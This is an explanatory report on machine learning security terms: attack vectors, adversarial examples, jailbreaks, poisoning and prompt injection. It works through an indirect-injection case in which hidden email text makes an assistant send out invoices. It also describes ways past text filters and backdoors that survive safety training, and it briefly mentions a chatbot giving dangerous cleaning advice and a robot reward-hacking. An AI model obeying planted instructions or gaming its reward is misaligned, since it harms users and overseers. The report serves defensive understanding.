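# Attack vectors in machine learning security: what counts as an adversarial input, how such inputs are classified, and how past failures reveal them

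## What do the basic terms of machine learning security mean?

Machine learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, is the study of how people attack and defend computer systems that contain a trained model. Some of the earliest attacks in the field, from 2006 and 2008, corrupted the training of a worm detector and a spam filter. Work on image recognition followed, and much current research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

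*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the field by type of system, predictive or generative. Predictive AI assigns a label or number to an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces new text, images or other media. Research communities use different words for similar things, and they have borrowed others from computer security, sometimes changing their meaning. "Attack vector" is the most awkward of these borrowed terms because it has several senses.

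### The parts of a deployed system

An attack on "a model" is usually an attack on a larger system that contains one. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a machine learning algorithm as a procedure that determines those parameters from data. After training, the developer usually freezes the parameters, and the model turns each input into an output. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and produces longer answers by repeating that step.

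David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A slightly enlarged version of that tool has all the usual parts:

- The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the employer writes and the software places ahead of other input: score each CV against the job description, keep salary bands private.
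- Filters check what goes in and what comes out. Some are word lists. Others are further models that label a text as harmful or harmless, and attackers can fool those too.
- Retrieved documents are passages that the software looks up and pastes into the model's input, such as the firm's hiring policy. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
- Tools are functions that the software runs when the model's output requests them, such as sending an email or booking an interview. A model that calls tools repeatedly, with each result feeding the next step, is an agent.
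- The channels are the ways material gets in: a chat box, an uploaded PDF, a photograph of a certificate, an incoming email, a web page that the agent opens.

A language model receives the text from all these parts as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues point out that instructions and data do not have separate channels, so the employer's rule and a sentence from an applicant's CV arrive in the same form. Developers try to keep them apart by marking off outside text and training models to give the real instructions priority. David C replies that such measures impose a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks, because the model only ever predicts the next token.

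The harm a failure causes also depends on the parts around the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database. They therefore count prompts, memory stores, tool connections, monitoring and human operators as parts of the system they study.

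### Security terms from an ordinary software case

The other basic terms are older than machine learning, and a malicious email attachment can explain them. On 26 January 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Office, CVE-2026-21509, that attackers were already using. An attacker who tricked someone into opening a malicious Office file could get past the program's protections and then steal files or install malware, according to *High Severity Vulnerability in Microsoft Office* (2026), a notice from CSA Singapore, the country's cyber security agency. Within days, attackers sent a Word attachment to more than 60 addresses, most of them in the Ukrainian government, in emails made to look as if they came from the national weather service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fancy Bear Exploits Microsoft Office Flaw in Ukraine, EU Cyber-Attacks*.

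The vulnerability is the weakness in Office, which relied too heavily on untrusted input when it made a security decision. It existed on every unpatched computer, including those that never received a bad file. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* covers both weaknesses that someone exploits on purpose and weaknesses triggered by accident, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang apply both senses to language models. IEEE's *Exploit* defines an exploit as the code, data or sequence of commands that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In the Office case, the exploit was the crafted Word document.

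NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as all the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, so it is wider than any one flaw. For Office, that means every route by which a document can reach the program, from email to shared folders. For the recruitment tool, it means every channel in the list above, and each new tool or document source adds to it.

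A threat model specifies who the attacker is and what goal, access and knowledge they have. (NIST uses *threat modeling* more broadly, for a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence.) In the Office case, the attacker wanted access to government computers, could email the staff, knew about the flaw and could not log in. For the recruitment tool, a reasonable threat model is an applicant who wants an interview and can upload one file, but cannot read the system prompt or see the score. A defence that stops this applicant may not stop an employee with access to the prompts and logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list such insiders alongside ordinary users, outsiders who plant text on web pages, and suppliers who tamper with model files. A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies which of these attackers it covers.

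Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Knowing the parameters lets the attacker calculate how each small change to an input will change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and typically can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that everyone uses. Researchers still run white-box tests to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

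The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is also less clear than the names suggest. Anyone can download an open-weight model, use white-box access to develop an attack on it, and then try that attack on a closed commercial model. Some of these attacks work, so keeping the weights secret helps a developer less than one might expect.

### Why a learned model differs from ordinary software

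Microsoft's engineers could find the faulty decision in Office and change it. Users of older versions had to install an update, and users of newer versions only had to restart the program. Very little of this applies to a trained model.

Engineers chose the recruitment tool's training data, architecture and measure of error, but training produced the rule it uses to score CVs. Because no programmer wrote that rule, there is usually no full specification to check the model against. The closest substitute is what the operator intended, which the system prompt records in part.

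Nobody can test every possible input to a model. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs just 100 tokens long is 50,000 to the power of 100, or about 10 to the power of 470. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test. The difference is that a programmer can reason about whole classes of input at once. In SQL injection, for example, text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine cannot interpret the submitted text as a command, whatever the text contains, so nobody needs to list the dangerous strings.

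Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove security under stated conditions. The learning algorithms now in wide use have no such proofs, and theorists have begun to publish results showing limits on what some popular defences can achieve. Ordinary software such as Microsoft Word has no security proof either. But most defences for models rest on the observation that they seem to work, which leaves them vulnerable to new attacks.

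A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The same input can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, whereas an image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same label each time. If an input triggers a failure in 1% of attempts, a single test has a 99% chance of missing it, and even 100 independent tests have only about a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour, because a single pass or fail is less informative than it would be for ordinary code.

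When a tester finds a failure, there is often no line of code to patch, because the bad output comes from the combined effect of a huge number of parameters. The developer can train the model further, reword the system prompt or add a filter, but each of these may stop the input that the tester found and not similar ones. David C particularly warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

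He advises assuming that outsiders can always mislead the model, and limiting what it can do when they succeed. If the recruitment tool reads files from strangers, it should not also be able to send emails in the employer's name. This advice works because the software around the model is ordinary code, and the employer can fix that part in the ordinary way.

### Attacks at training time and inputs at deployment

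An attacker can interfere with a model during training or after its release. Interference during training is called poisoning. The attacker adds bad examples to the training data or changes the parameters directly, and the damage stays in the model. Developers who collect training text from the open web are exposed to this because an attacker can buy an expired domain that a dataset still links to and put new content there. Some poisoned models have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have shown that backdoors can survive later safety training.

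After a model is deployed, its parameters normally stay fixed and the attacker acts only through the input. The attacker may want to cause a wrong label, a forbidden answer or an unauthorised action, or to obtain private information about the training data.

Attacks on products that keep learning from their users can be hard to classify as either poisoning or deployment-time attacks. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours users had corrupted it so badly that the company withdrew it. Attackers tried something similar on Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Each message was both an input to a deployed system and a piece of training data. A message counts as poisoning only if it changed the model's parameters. A misleading document that someone plants in the recruitment tool's retrieval store is therefore a deployment-time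 input, although many authors call that poisoning too. The rest of this report covers inputs sent at deployment.

### Names for the main deployment-time attacks

An adversarial example is an ordinary input that has been changed slightly to make a model err. A few marks on a stop sign, for instance, can lead an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training or filters should block. For example, if a storytelling app bans rude words, a child might still get it to swear by asking for a grumpy pirate.

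Direct prompt injection is text from the user that the model wrongly treats as overriding the operator's instructions. For example, a customer might tell a shop's assistant that company policy now requires it to answer in rhyme, and the assistant might then do so.

Indirect prompt injection is text of the same kind contained in external content, such as an email, web page or file. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the software to approve them, and the recruiter gets a favourable score without ever seeing the line.

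Red teaming means attacking one's own system, by hand or automatically, to find its failures. Before launching the recruitment tool, the employer might ask a few colleagues to spend a week submitting trick CVs.

These terms overlap, and authors define them differently. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, which makes it closely related to direct prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as a subclass of prompt injection or as one of its possible goals, alongside data theft and tool misuse. Even the NIST taxonomy defines "adversarial example" in two ways. Its main text requires the altered input to resemble the original, while its glossary requires only a modified input that makes the model misbehave.

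The two attacks also differ in who is harmed. The user breaks the rules in a jailbreak, but is often the victim of an indirect prompt injection and may only have asked for a summary.

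## What does "attack vector" mean in security and in machine learning?

Security engineers borrowed the word "vector" from epidemiology, where it means an agent that carries an infection to a new host. Vectors include living things such as mosquitoes and bats and, according to IBM's *What is an attack vector?*, lifeless ones such as syringes and paper money. Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from one person to the next, so health officials can reduce infections by draining the ponds where mosquitoes breed, even without a cure.

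"Computer virus" is a similarly borrowed term. Scientific American recounts that Len Adleman, a thesis adviser, told his student Fred Cohen that the program Cohen had in mind resembled a biological virus, which reproduces using the resources of the cell it attacks. Cohen published a paper on the idea in 1984. According to Symantec, it covered how viruses could get into a system and what they could do there. "Attack vector" refers to the way in.

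### Source, content and processor

In 2016 NIST published a draft guide, Special Publication 800-154, with a definition that is precise enough to apply to language models. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, describe an attack vector as one segment of the path that an attack takes to a vulnerability. Each segment has three parts:

- a source, which is where the malicious content comes from, such as a website or a mail server
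- the malicious content
- a processor, which is the possibly vulnerable component that handles the content

One of the guide's examples is a malicious web page (content) that a vulnerable browser (processor) downloads from a website (source). The processor can also be a person, as when a caller (source) uses a made-up story (content) to get a password out of an employee (processor). Public comment on the draft guide closed in April 2016, and in January 2025 NIST was still planning to finalise it.

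The Microsoft Office attack described earlier has the same three parts. The source was the emails that appeared to come from a weather service, the content was the Word document, and the processor was an unpatched copy of Office. The vulnerability was in the processor, and the exploit was the content. Defenders could have stopped the attack at any of the three parts, by blocking the sender, detecting the file or updating Office.

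Suppose an office manager uses an email assistant built on a language model. It has one tool for reading her inbox and another for sending mail in her name. An outsider emails her what looks like a routine note from a supplier. Below the signature, the outsider has added instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward her latest invoices to an outside address. When she asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the software pastes the note into the model's input, the model outputs a call to the sending tool, and the software sends the invoices.

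In this example, the source is the outsider's message, which arrives through the inbox, and the content is the hidden text. The processor is the assistant, which consists of the model and the software that carries out its requests. The weakness lies partly in the model, which treated a stranger's text as instructions, and partly in the software, which sent the mail without any check. The adversarial input is the content, which is only one part of the vector.

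The other two parts determine how much harm the content can do. If the assistant had no sending tool, the hidden text might still spoil the summary but could not make the assistant send anything. If the manager pasted the text into the chat box herself, it would come from her instead of from an email, and a model that gives users more authority than incoming mail might be more likely to comply.

The word "segment" is also useful because an attack can have more than one. Suppose the hidden text also makes the assistant forward the note to the manager's colleagues, who use the same product. The manager's account is then the source for the next segment, and her colleagues' assistants are the processors. A filter that screens only messages from outside senders would let these through.

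### The Attack Vector metric in CVSS

Software companies and security teams also see the term in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. According to the NVD, NIST's public database of such flaws, CVSS turns a flaw's main characteristics into a number. Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023.

One of the characteristics that goes into the score has the name Attack Vector, and it has a much narrower meaning than in the NIST draft. It records only how remote the attacker can be. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists four values:

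- Network: the attacker can be several network hops away, possibly anywhere on the internet.
- Adjacent: the attacker must be nearby or on the same restricted network, for example within Bluetooth range or on the same Wi-Fi.
- Local: the attacker works through access to the machine itself, or tricks a legitimate user into doing something there, such as opening a malicious document.
- Physical: the attacker must touch the device.

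The score is higher when the attacker can be more remote, on the assumption that far more people can reach a flaw over a network than can physically access a particular laptop.

Under CERT/CC's wording, the Office flaw would count as Local because the victim had to open a document, even though the attackers sent that document over the internet. Email was an essential part of the attack vector in the NIST sense, but it doesn't affect the attack vector in the CVSS sense.

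CVSS covers some of the missing circumstances in other metrics. CERT/CC shows how version 4.0 combines Attack Vector with two of these, the privileges an attacker needs beforehand and what another person must do. The 36 possible combinations fall into three levels. The top level contains only attacks over a network that need no privileges and no other person. Any flaw that needs physical contact falls into the bottom level.

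For the email assistant, an analyst would probably choose Network and no privileges, since anyone can email the manager. The third metric depends on how the product works. If the assistant reads mail only when the manager asks for a summary, she unknowingly takes part in the attack, and the flaw falls into the middle level. If the assistant processes each message on arrival, nobody but the attacker needs to do anything, and the flaw reaches the top level. This difference is useful to someone deciding whether to switch on automatic reading, whether or not CVSS scores suit attacks on models.

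But a hidden instruction would have the same Attack Vector value, Network, whether it came in an email, on a web page or in a document that a stranger shared online. An engineer therefore can't use this metric to learn which channel to guard.

Two other meanings of "vector" can cause confusion because neither refers to a route of attack. A CVSS "vector string" is the line of abbreviations that records the values an analyst chose. In machine learning, a vector is usually a list of numbers, and a "vector database" stores documents in that form so that software can find related passages.

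### Four usages in machine learning

Some machine learning papers stay close to the security meaning. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) applies "attack vector" to what an attacker can use against the exposed parts of a system, given the information they have. Other authors use the term for at least four things: a class of attack, a style of question, an entry channel and, more loosely, the harmful input itself.

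In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020) use "attack vector" to mean a class of attack. They name two against neural networks, adversarial inputs and poisoned models, and define each as a search problem.

To make an adversarial input, an attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and searches for a changed version of an ordinary input that brings the model's output as close as possible to a label the attacker has chosen. The change must stay within a limit, usually written ε (epsilon). For an image, this often means that no pixel may change by more than ε. To poison a model, the attacker keeps the input fixed and searches for changed parameters that produce the chosen label. A limit δ (delta) caps how far the model's predictions on other inputs may shift.

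Pang and colleagues then combine the two searches into one, in which the attacker may change both the input and the model. If δ is zero, the attacker cannot change the model and can only search for an ordinary adversarial example. If ε is zero, the attacker can change only the model, which is poisoning. Larger changes to the input are easier to see, and larger changes to the model disturb its behaviour more on inputs that the attacker does not care about. In their experiments, which included a skin cancer screening system, using one method made the other considerably more effective.

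In this usage, a "vector" is whatever the attacker changes. This definition suits a comparison of the two methods, but it omits how the changed image or model reaches the victim. The paper covers delivery separately in its threat model, where the victim reuses a model that an untrusted third party trained. In NIST's terms, the third party is the source, the altered parameters are the content and the system that loads them is the processor. A backdoor attack involves a second vector, because the attacker must also deliver an input containing the trigger.

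Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, also list classes of attack as vectors, but assign each one to a phase of the machine learning pipeline, such as poisoning to the training and testing data and evasion to the prediction phase. This works fairly well for a classifier, since the name of the attack also indicates roughly where it happens, but less well for a language model with tools, where a prompt injection can arrive at several points.

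Red teamers often use "attack vector" for a style of question. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, define their vectors as "specific questioning styles" meant to draw out inappropriate answers. They took the idea from the manual red teaming of Meta's Llama 2 models, which Touvron and colleagues described in 2023. Their six vectors are:

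- direct, a plain question about a risky subject
- implicit, a remark that only hints at a risk, such as a user saying that life feels hopeless
- realistic, a question set in a detailed scenario or true story
- role play, a request that the model take on a character
- false premise, a question that takes something untrue or distorted for granted
- dilemma, a question in the form of a moral or practical choice

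The paper counts the direct style as one of its six attack vectors, although it describes that style as using no attack vector. The direct style serves as a baseline. The researchers crossed the six styles with 2,255 specific topics, grouped under eight kinds of risk, and had a language model write about 128,000 test questions. In later tests, a second model played the attacker in five-round conversations. Every question, regardless of style, reached the target model as a user's turn in a chat.

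Perel (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, uses "vectors" in much the same way, to mean types of attack. The four types are direct requests, role-playing, context manipulation (placing the request inside an innocent-looking scenario) and obfuscation (disguising the text with codes or odd spellings). Perel tested each type 80 times, and again all 320 attempts were prompts.

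Testers have good reason to call the wording "the vector", because it is the only one of NIST's three parts that varies in these tests. The attacker is always the user and the chat box is the only way in, so the source never changes. The processor is the same chat model for every question in a given run. The same usage causes problems for a system with an inbox and tools, where the source can vary too.

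Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss such systems in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, and their usage is the closest of the four to NIST's. (The first authors of the 2024 and 2026 papers are different Zhangs.) They divide the workflow of an application built on a large language model into eight stages, from the user's first prompt to the delivered answer, and link each attack vector to the stages where it can appear. They list three vectors for prompt injection: text in the user's input, in documents the software retrieves, and in results that tools return. Their example of a tool result is close to the manager's case, with an agent that searches a mailbox and gets back an email posing as an error notice and containing an instruction to delete a project folder.

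The division matters because defenders can look for different things at each stage:

- For the user's input, they can check the raw text for suspicious phrases, or for fake markers that make it look as if the user's text has ended and new instructions have begun.
- For retrieved documents, they can also log where each one came from, who wrote it and whether it has changed unexpectedly.
- For tool results, they can check the format, since a field that should contain only "true" or "false" should not contain a paragraph. They can also look for commands where there should be data, and record whether the text ended up near the end of the model's input, where the model is more likely to follow it.

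This position paper argues for such monitoring but doesn't test it, so it is better evidence for where to look than for how much a defender would catch. The check on tool results is also difficult to apply to email, because free text has no strict format and ordinary messages often contain commands ("please send me the contract by Friday").

The same paper also uses the term most loosely. Its table of 14 threat categories lists "oversized requests" and "adversarial multi-modal inputs" as attack vectors, but these are kinds of input, with no channel specified. The table also includes gradual change in the data that users send, which needs no attacker. Its caption treats "attack vectors" and "attack surfaces" as alternatives, though a surface is a set of points and a vector is one way of using them. The text explains each entry, so the mixture does little harm within the paper, but a security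 checklist copied from the table would list different kinds of things together.

The manager's email has a different "attack vector" under each usage:

| Usage | Paper | The vector in the email example | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of attack | Pang and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | Which channel it came through |
| Style of question | Zhang and colleagues (2024) | The way the hidden request is worded, for example as an urgent order from the accounts department | The inbox and the sending tool |
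| Entry channel or stage | Zhang and colleagues (2026) | The results that the mail-reading tool returns | The wording, and what the assistant is able to do next |
| The harmful input itself | Zhang and colleagues (2026), in parts of their table | The email, or only its hidden text | How it got in, and why the assistant acted on it |

### Where practitioners place attack vectors

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "attack vector" to mean a class of attack. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, mostly project managers, researchers and engineers. They asked each person to sketch a machine learning project on a digital whiteboard, then presented three attack vectors and asked them to add the relevant ones to the sketch. The three were evasion, poisoning and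 membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

The participants placed the starting points of attacks mainly at the model itself, at the input to the pipeline, or in the deployment environment, meaning the software and hardware on which the model runs. One participant marked the input and output of the pipeline, explaining that a competitor might tamper with the labelled data and a customer might send the system many queries. Another drew each attack as a series of arrows from one component to the next, which is close to NIST's idea of a path made of segments.

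The way the interviews were conducted weakens the study as evidence that practitioners naturally think in terms of routes. The interviewers had people draw a pipeline before discussing attacks, and had prepared a question about where in the pipeline security problems had started. Both would encourage answers about location. Even so, some people could not narrow down the location. One, when pressed about a specific threat, said it was "like everywhere".

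Bieringer and colleagues also found that participants often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. One began by discussing evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python library, when the researchers had meant a hidden behaviour in the model. The researchers treat this as a gap in understanding, and it does matter for choosing defences, because replacing a malicious library does not remove a hidden behaviour from a model. But the participants' answers are fairly sensible as descriptions of the routes an attacker might take, since interfering with a company's model may well be easier through a library or a stolen key than through a carefully altered image.

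### Taking the content for the whole vector

Calling an adversarial input an attack vector makes it easy to mistake the number of inputs for the number of routes. Suppose a tester writes 500 versions of the hidden text in the supplier's note. By NIST's definition, these 500 adversarial inputs are one vector because they share a source and a processor. Souppaya and Scarfone's examples support this count because they name kinds of content, such as a malicious attachment, rather than individual files.

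The difference between these meanings can have a large effect on testing. Suppose the manager's assistant takes in text from five places: the chat box, email bodies, attachments, calendar invitations and web pages. If a red team has six styles of wording to try, there are 30 combinations of place and style. A team that works only through the chat box covers six of them, whether it writes 60 prompts or 128,000. The company could truthfully report that it had tested "six attack vectors" with a huge number of prompts, without having sent the assistant any malicious emails.

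The 2024 red-teaming study was designed to test whether chat models would give harmful answers to their own users, and the chat box is the right place to test that. But a good result there is not evidence about how an agent that reads email from strangers would behave.

A similar mistake occurs in defence. After the invoices leak, the company might add a filter that blocks the exact sentence from the supplier's note. The attacker can reword it, as David C warned about lists of bad phrases in general. The monitoring paper by Zhang and colleagues describes other ways to get past text filters. Attackers can put invisible characters between the letters of a word, so that a person can still read it but a simple text filter no longer matches it. They can also put the instruction in a picture, where text filters miss it until a later step in the software extracts the words. In each case the outsider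 can still write to the inbox, and the assistant can still send mail.

Filtering content is still worth doing, since it stops careless attackers and makes attacks harder for the others. But the company could also act on the other two parts, the source and the processor. It could keep mail from unknown senders out of the assistant's input. That would block the supplier's note, but the assistant would also miss messages from new customers, and the defense would fail if an attacker had taken over a real supplier's account. The company could also have the software show the manager each outgoing message and wait for her approval. This works however the attacker words the text, but it depends on her reading what she approves, and she may stop doing so after fifty harmless requests.

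Of the two, I expect the change to the processor to last longer, because it does not depend on predicting who will attack or what they will write.

The opposite mistake is to block one route and leave the weakness unfixed. If the company only stops the assistant from reading outside email, the same hidden text can arrive in a calendar invitation, and the assistant can still send the invoices.

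## When does an input count as adversarial or bad?

In NIST's three-part definition of an attack vector, the adversarial input is the content, such as an altered image or hidden text in an email. People disagree about which inputs count as adversarial. A bad input is any input that triggers an unwanted output, intentionally or not. An adversarial input is one that someone chose or crafted to make a model violate what its operator intends. An input can be either one without being the other.

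Researchers and standards bodies have proposed three tests. Under the closeness test, an input counts if it is almost identical to one that the model handles correctly. The intent test depends on whether someone sent the input to cause a failure, and the specification test on whether the output broke a rule or the operator's wishes. These tests give different answers for the following four inputs:

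- Perturbed image: someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a stop sign, and a classifier labels it a speed limit sign.
- Natural photograph: a walker uploads an unedited picture of a swimming alligator, and a classifier labels it a cliff.
- Innocent question: a tenant asks a chatbot how to remove bathroom mould, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas.
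- Refused request: a man asks a chatbot to help him break into his ex-partner's email account, and the chatbot refuses.

### Closeness to a correctly handled input

The closeness test has an exact form. An altered input x′ is adversarial if there is an ordinary input x, with correct answer y, such that

f(x) = y,  f(x′) ≠ y  and  ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, the double bars denote the size of the change, and p determines how that size is measured. If p is infinity, the size is the largest change to any single pixel, and if p is 0, it is the number of pixels that changed. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as an example of ε for images, which lets each pixel move by up to eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

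The definition assumes that the model gets x right and that every input within ε of x has the same correct label as x. The second assumption makes the test easy to run, because nobody has to look at x′ to know its correct label.

This distance is a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. That is the largest possible change under any choice of p, yet a viewer would barely notice it. The problem is worse for text, where adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but reverses the meaning. Conversely, Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which changes the characters completely but keeps the meaning of the request.

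Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raise a more basic objection, which is that real attackers rarely have to keep their changes small. They found more than fifty papers on defences that gave the attacker the same task: take a randomly drawn input, change it by at most ε and cause an error. Real attackers have limits too, but these depend on what the attacker wants:

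- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border.
- Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant needs a sound that won't alarm the people in the room. Any such sound will do.
- A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face can show the camera anything at all.

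Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an unnoticeable change and found none. A subtle change can go undiscovered for longer, but an attacker who can't make one can usually make a bigger change instead. Researchers often justify studying tiny changes with the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. That attacker could work out a pattern of faint marks, but could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind sometimes blows signs over.

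Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break this defence when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer's team changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digits readable. The defended model misclassified every altered image. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, and typically needed only six attempts to find an error. The defence was not designed for such changes, so these errors don't show that it failed at its intended task. But a good score under the closeness test is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who ignores ε.

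Some evidence from real attacks supports them. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Because the sample contained only uncertain pages, it would have missed any more refined attack that made the detector confidently accept a page.

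### Natural photographs that models misread

The alligator photograph fails the closeness test because nobody altered it, so there is no original x to compare it with. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 unaltered photographs like it (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of animal and object, and deleted any that either of two versions of ResNet-50, a common classifier, labelled correctly. They also deleted pictures if either version gave the correct label more than 15% confidence, then chose clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and kept 80.

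A different classifier, DenseNet-121, got only about 2% of the final set right, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Ordinary classifiers of the time usually scored at least 90% on standard photographs of the same 200 classes. The low score shows that different models shared many of the same mistakes, but it overstates how often classifiers fail on real photographs, because the researchers had thrown away the easy ones. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small changes by showing it altered inputs with the correct labels, lowered accuracy on the final set.

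Nobody altered the pictures, so "adversarial" can refer only to the way the researchers selected them. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) uses the name more loosely, defining natural adversarial examples as all realistic images that the model mislabels, with no distance involved. Under that definition, "adversarial" means the same as "misclassified" for real photographs.

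*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) keeps the closeness test but reverses it, so a misclassified photograph counts as adversarial if some imperceptible change would make the model label it correctly. The alligator photograph labelled "cliff" is adversarial if a tiny edit would change the label to "alligator", and an ordinary error if only a large edit would. This distinction is useful for studying a model's decision boundaries, but the walker gets the same wrong label either way.

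### The intent of the sender

Gilmer and colleagues prefer a definition by Ian Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake. They take this to mean that whether an input is adversarial depends on who supplied it. On this reading, the alligator photograph causes an ordinary error when the walker uploads it, but it is an attack when someone chooses the same file to get past a filter for wildlife pictures.

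The simplest adversarial attack, called the test set attack, is to submit unmodified inputs in the hope that the model gets one wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, did much the same for fun with objects such as a granola bar. Many published defences against small changes to inputs made models less accurate on ordinary inputs, and therefore easier to attack in this way.

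A sender can intend a failure without intending any harm. *DACE* (2026) describes a training method in which a model rewrites harmless requests so that they look like jailbreaks, to find out which ones a chatbot wrongly refuses. It calls the results "adversarial benign prompts". The requests are harmless, but the prompts are adversarial under the intent test because they are meant to cause a mistake, in this case a refusal. Red teamers also send adversarial inputs without malice.

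A bigger problem is that intent is hard to observe. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of intentional failure. In seven of them, the attacker breaks no access rule and sends queries as any customer would, so the access records look normal. An input's wording can also mislead. In one harmless example from *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a user opens with a famous jailbreak phrase and then asks for help adding up some figures. In another, a user pastes in a programmer's list of files to skip, in which several lines begin with the word "Ignore".

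The published documents also disagree about failures that no attacker caused. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures, including plain inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy, which catalogues attacks on models.

Siva Kumar and colleagues list perturbation attacks as intentional failures and natural adversarial examples as unintentional ones, together with five other unintentional failures, such as a system that meets conditions unlike those in its tests. The division helps engineers work out whom to contact about a failure, but it is not entirely clean. The paper describes unintentional failures as "formally correct but completely unsafe". That fits a robot that earns its reward by a dangerous shortcut, but not a model that labels an alligator "cliff", because that label is wrong. The paper also says that natural adversarial examples come from hard negative mining, which is a deliberate search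 through a large collection for inputs that the model gets wrong, even though it lists them as unintentional.

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) treat any input as an attack if it may lead to output that the developer of the model or of the surrounding system did not intend, regardless of the user's motive. They argue that motives are often ambiguous, so an adversary can be a harmless user who triggers a failure by accident or out of curiosity.

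This approach suits their purpose of building structured arguments that a system is safe and meets the EU's AI Act. They treat every unintended output that reaches a user as an incident, whatever the motive or the result. The advice about bleach would be an incident as soon as the tenant received it. It would become a serious incident, with a legal duty to report it, if he followed it and badly damaged his lungs.

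Taken literally, though, that definition covers almost every input. A chatbot usually picks its words with some randomness, so nearly any question *may* lead to a bad answer on some attempt. The definition needs a threshold, such as a failure rate above one in a thousand, before a team can use it to sort inputs. Calling the tenant an adversary could also lead the team to respond in the wrong way, such as by blocking his account.

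### Violation of a specification

Under the specification test, an input x is bad for a model f if the output f(x) falls outside A(x), the set of acceptable outputs for x. Such an output is called an unexpected output. The sender and history of the input don't matter. If the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the useful quantity is the probability that an answer falls outside A(x).

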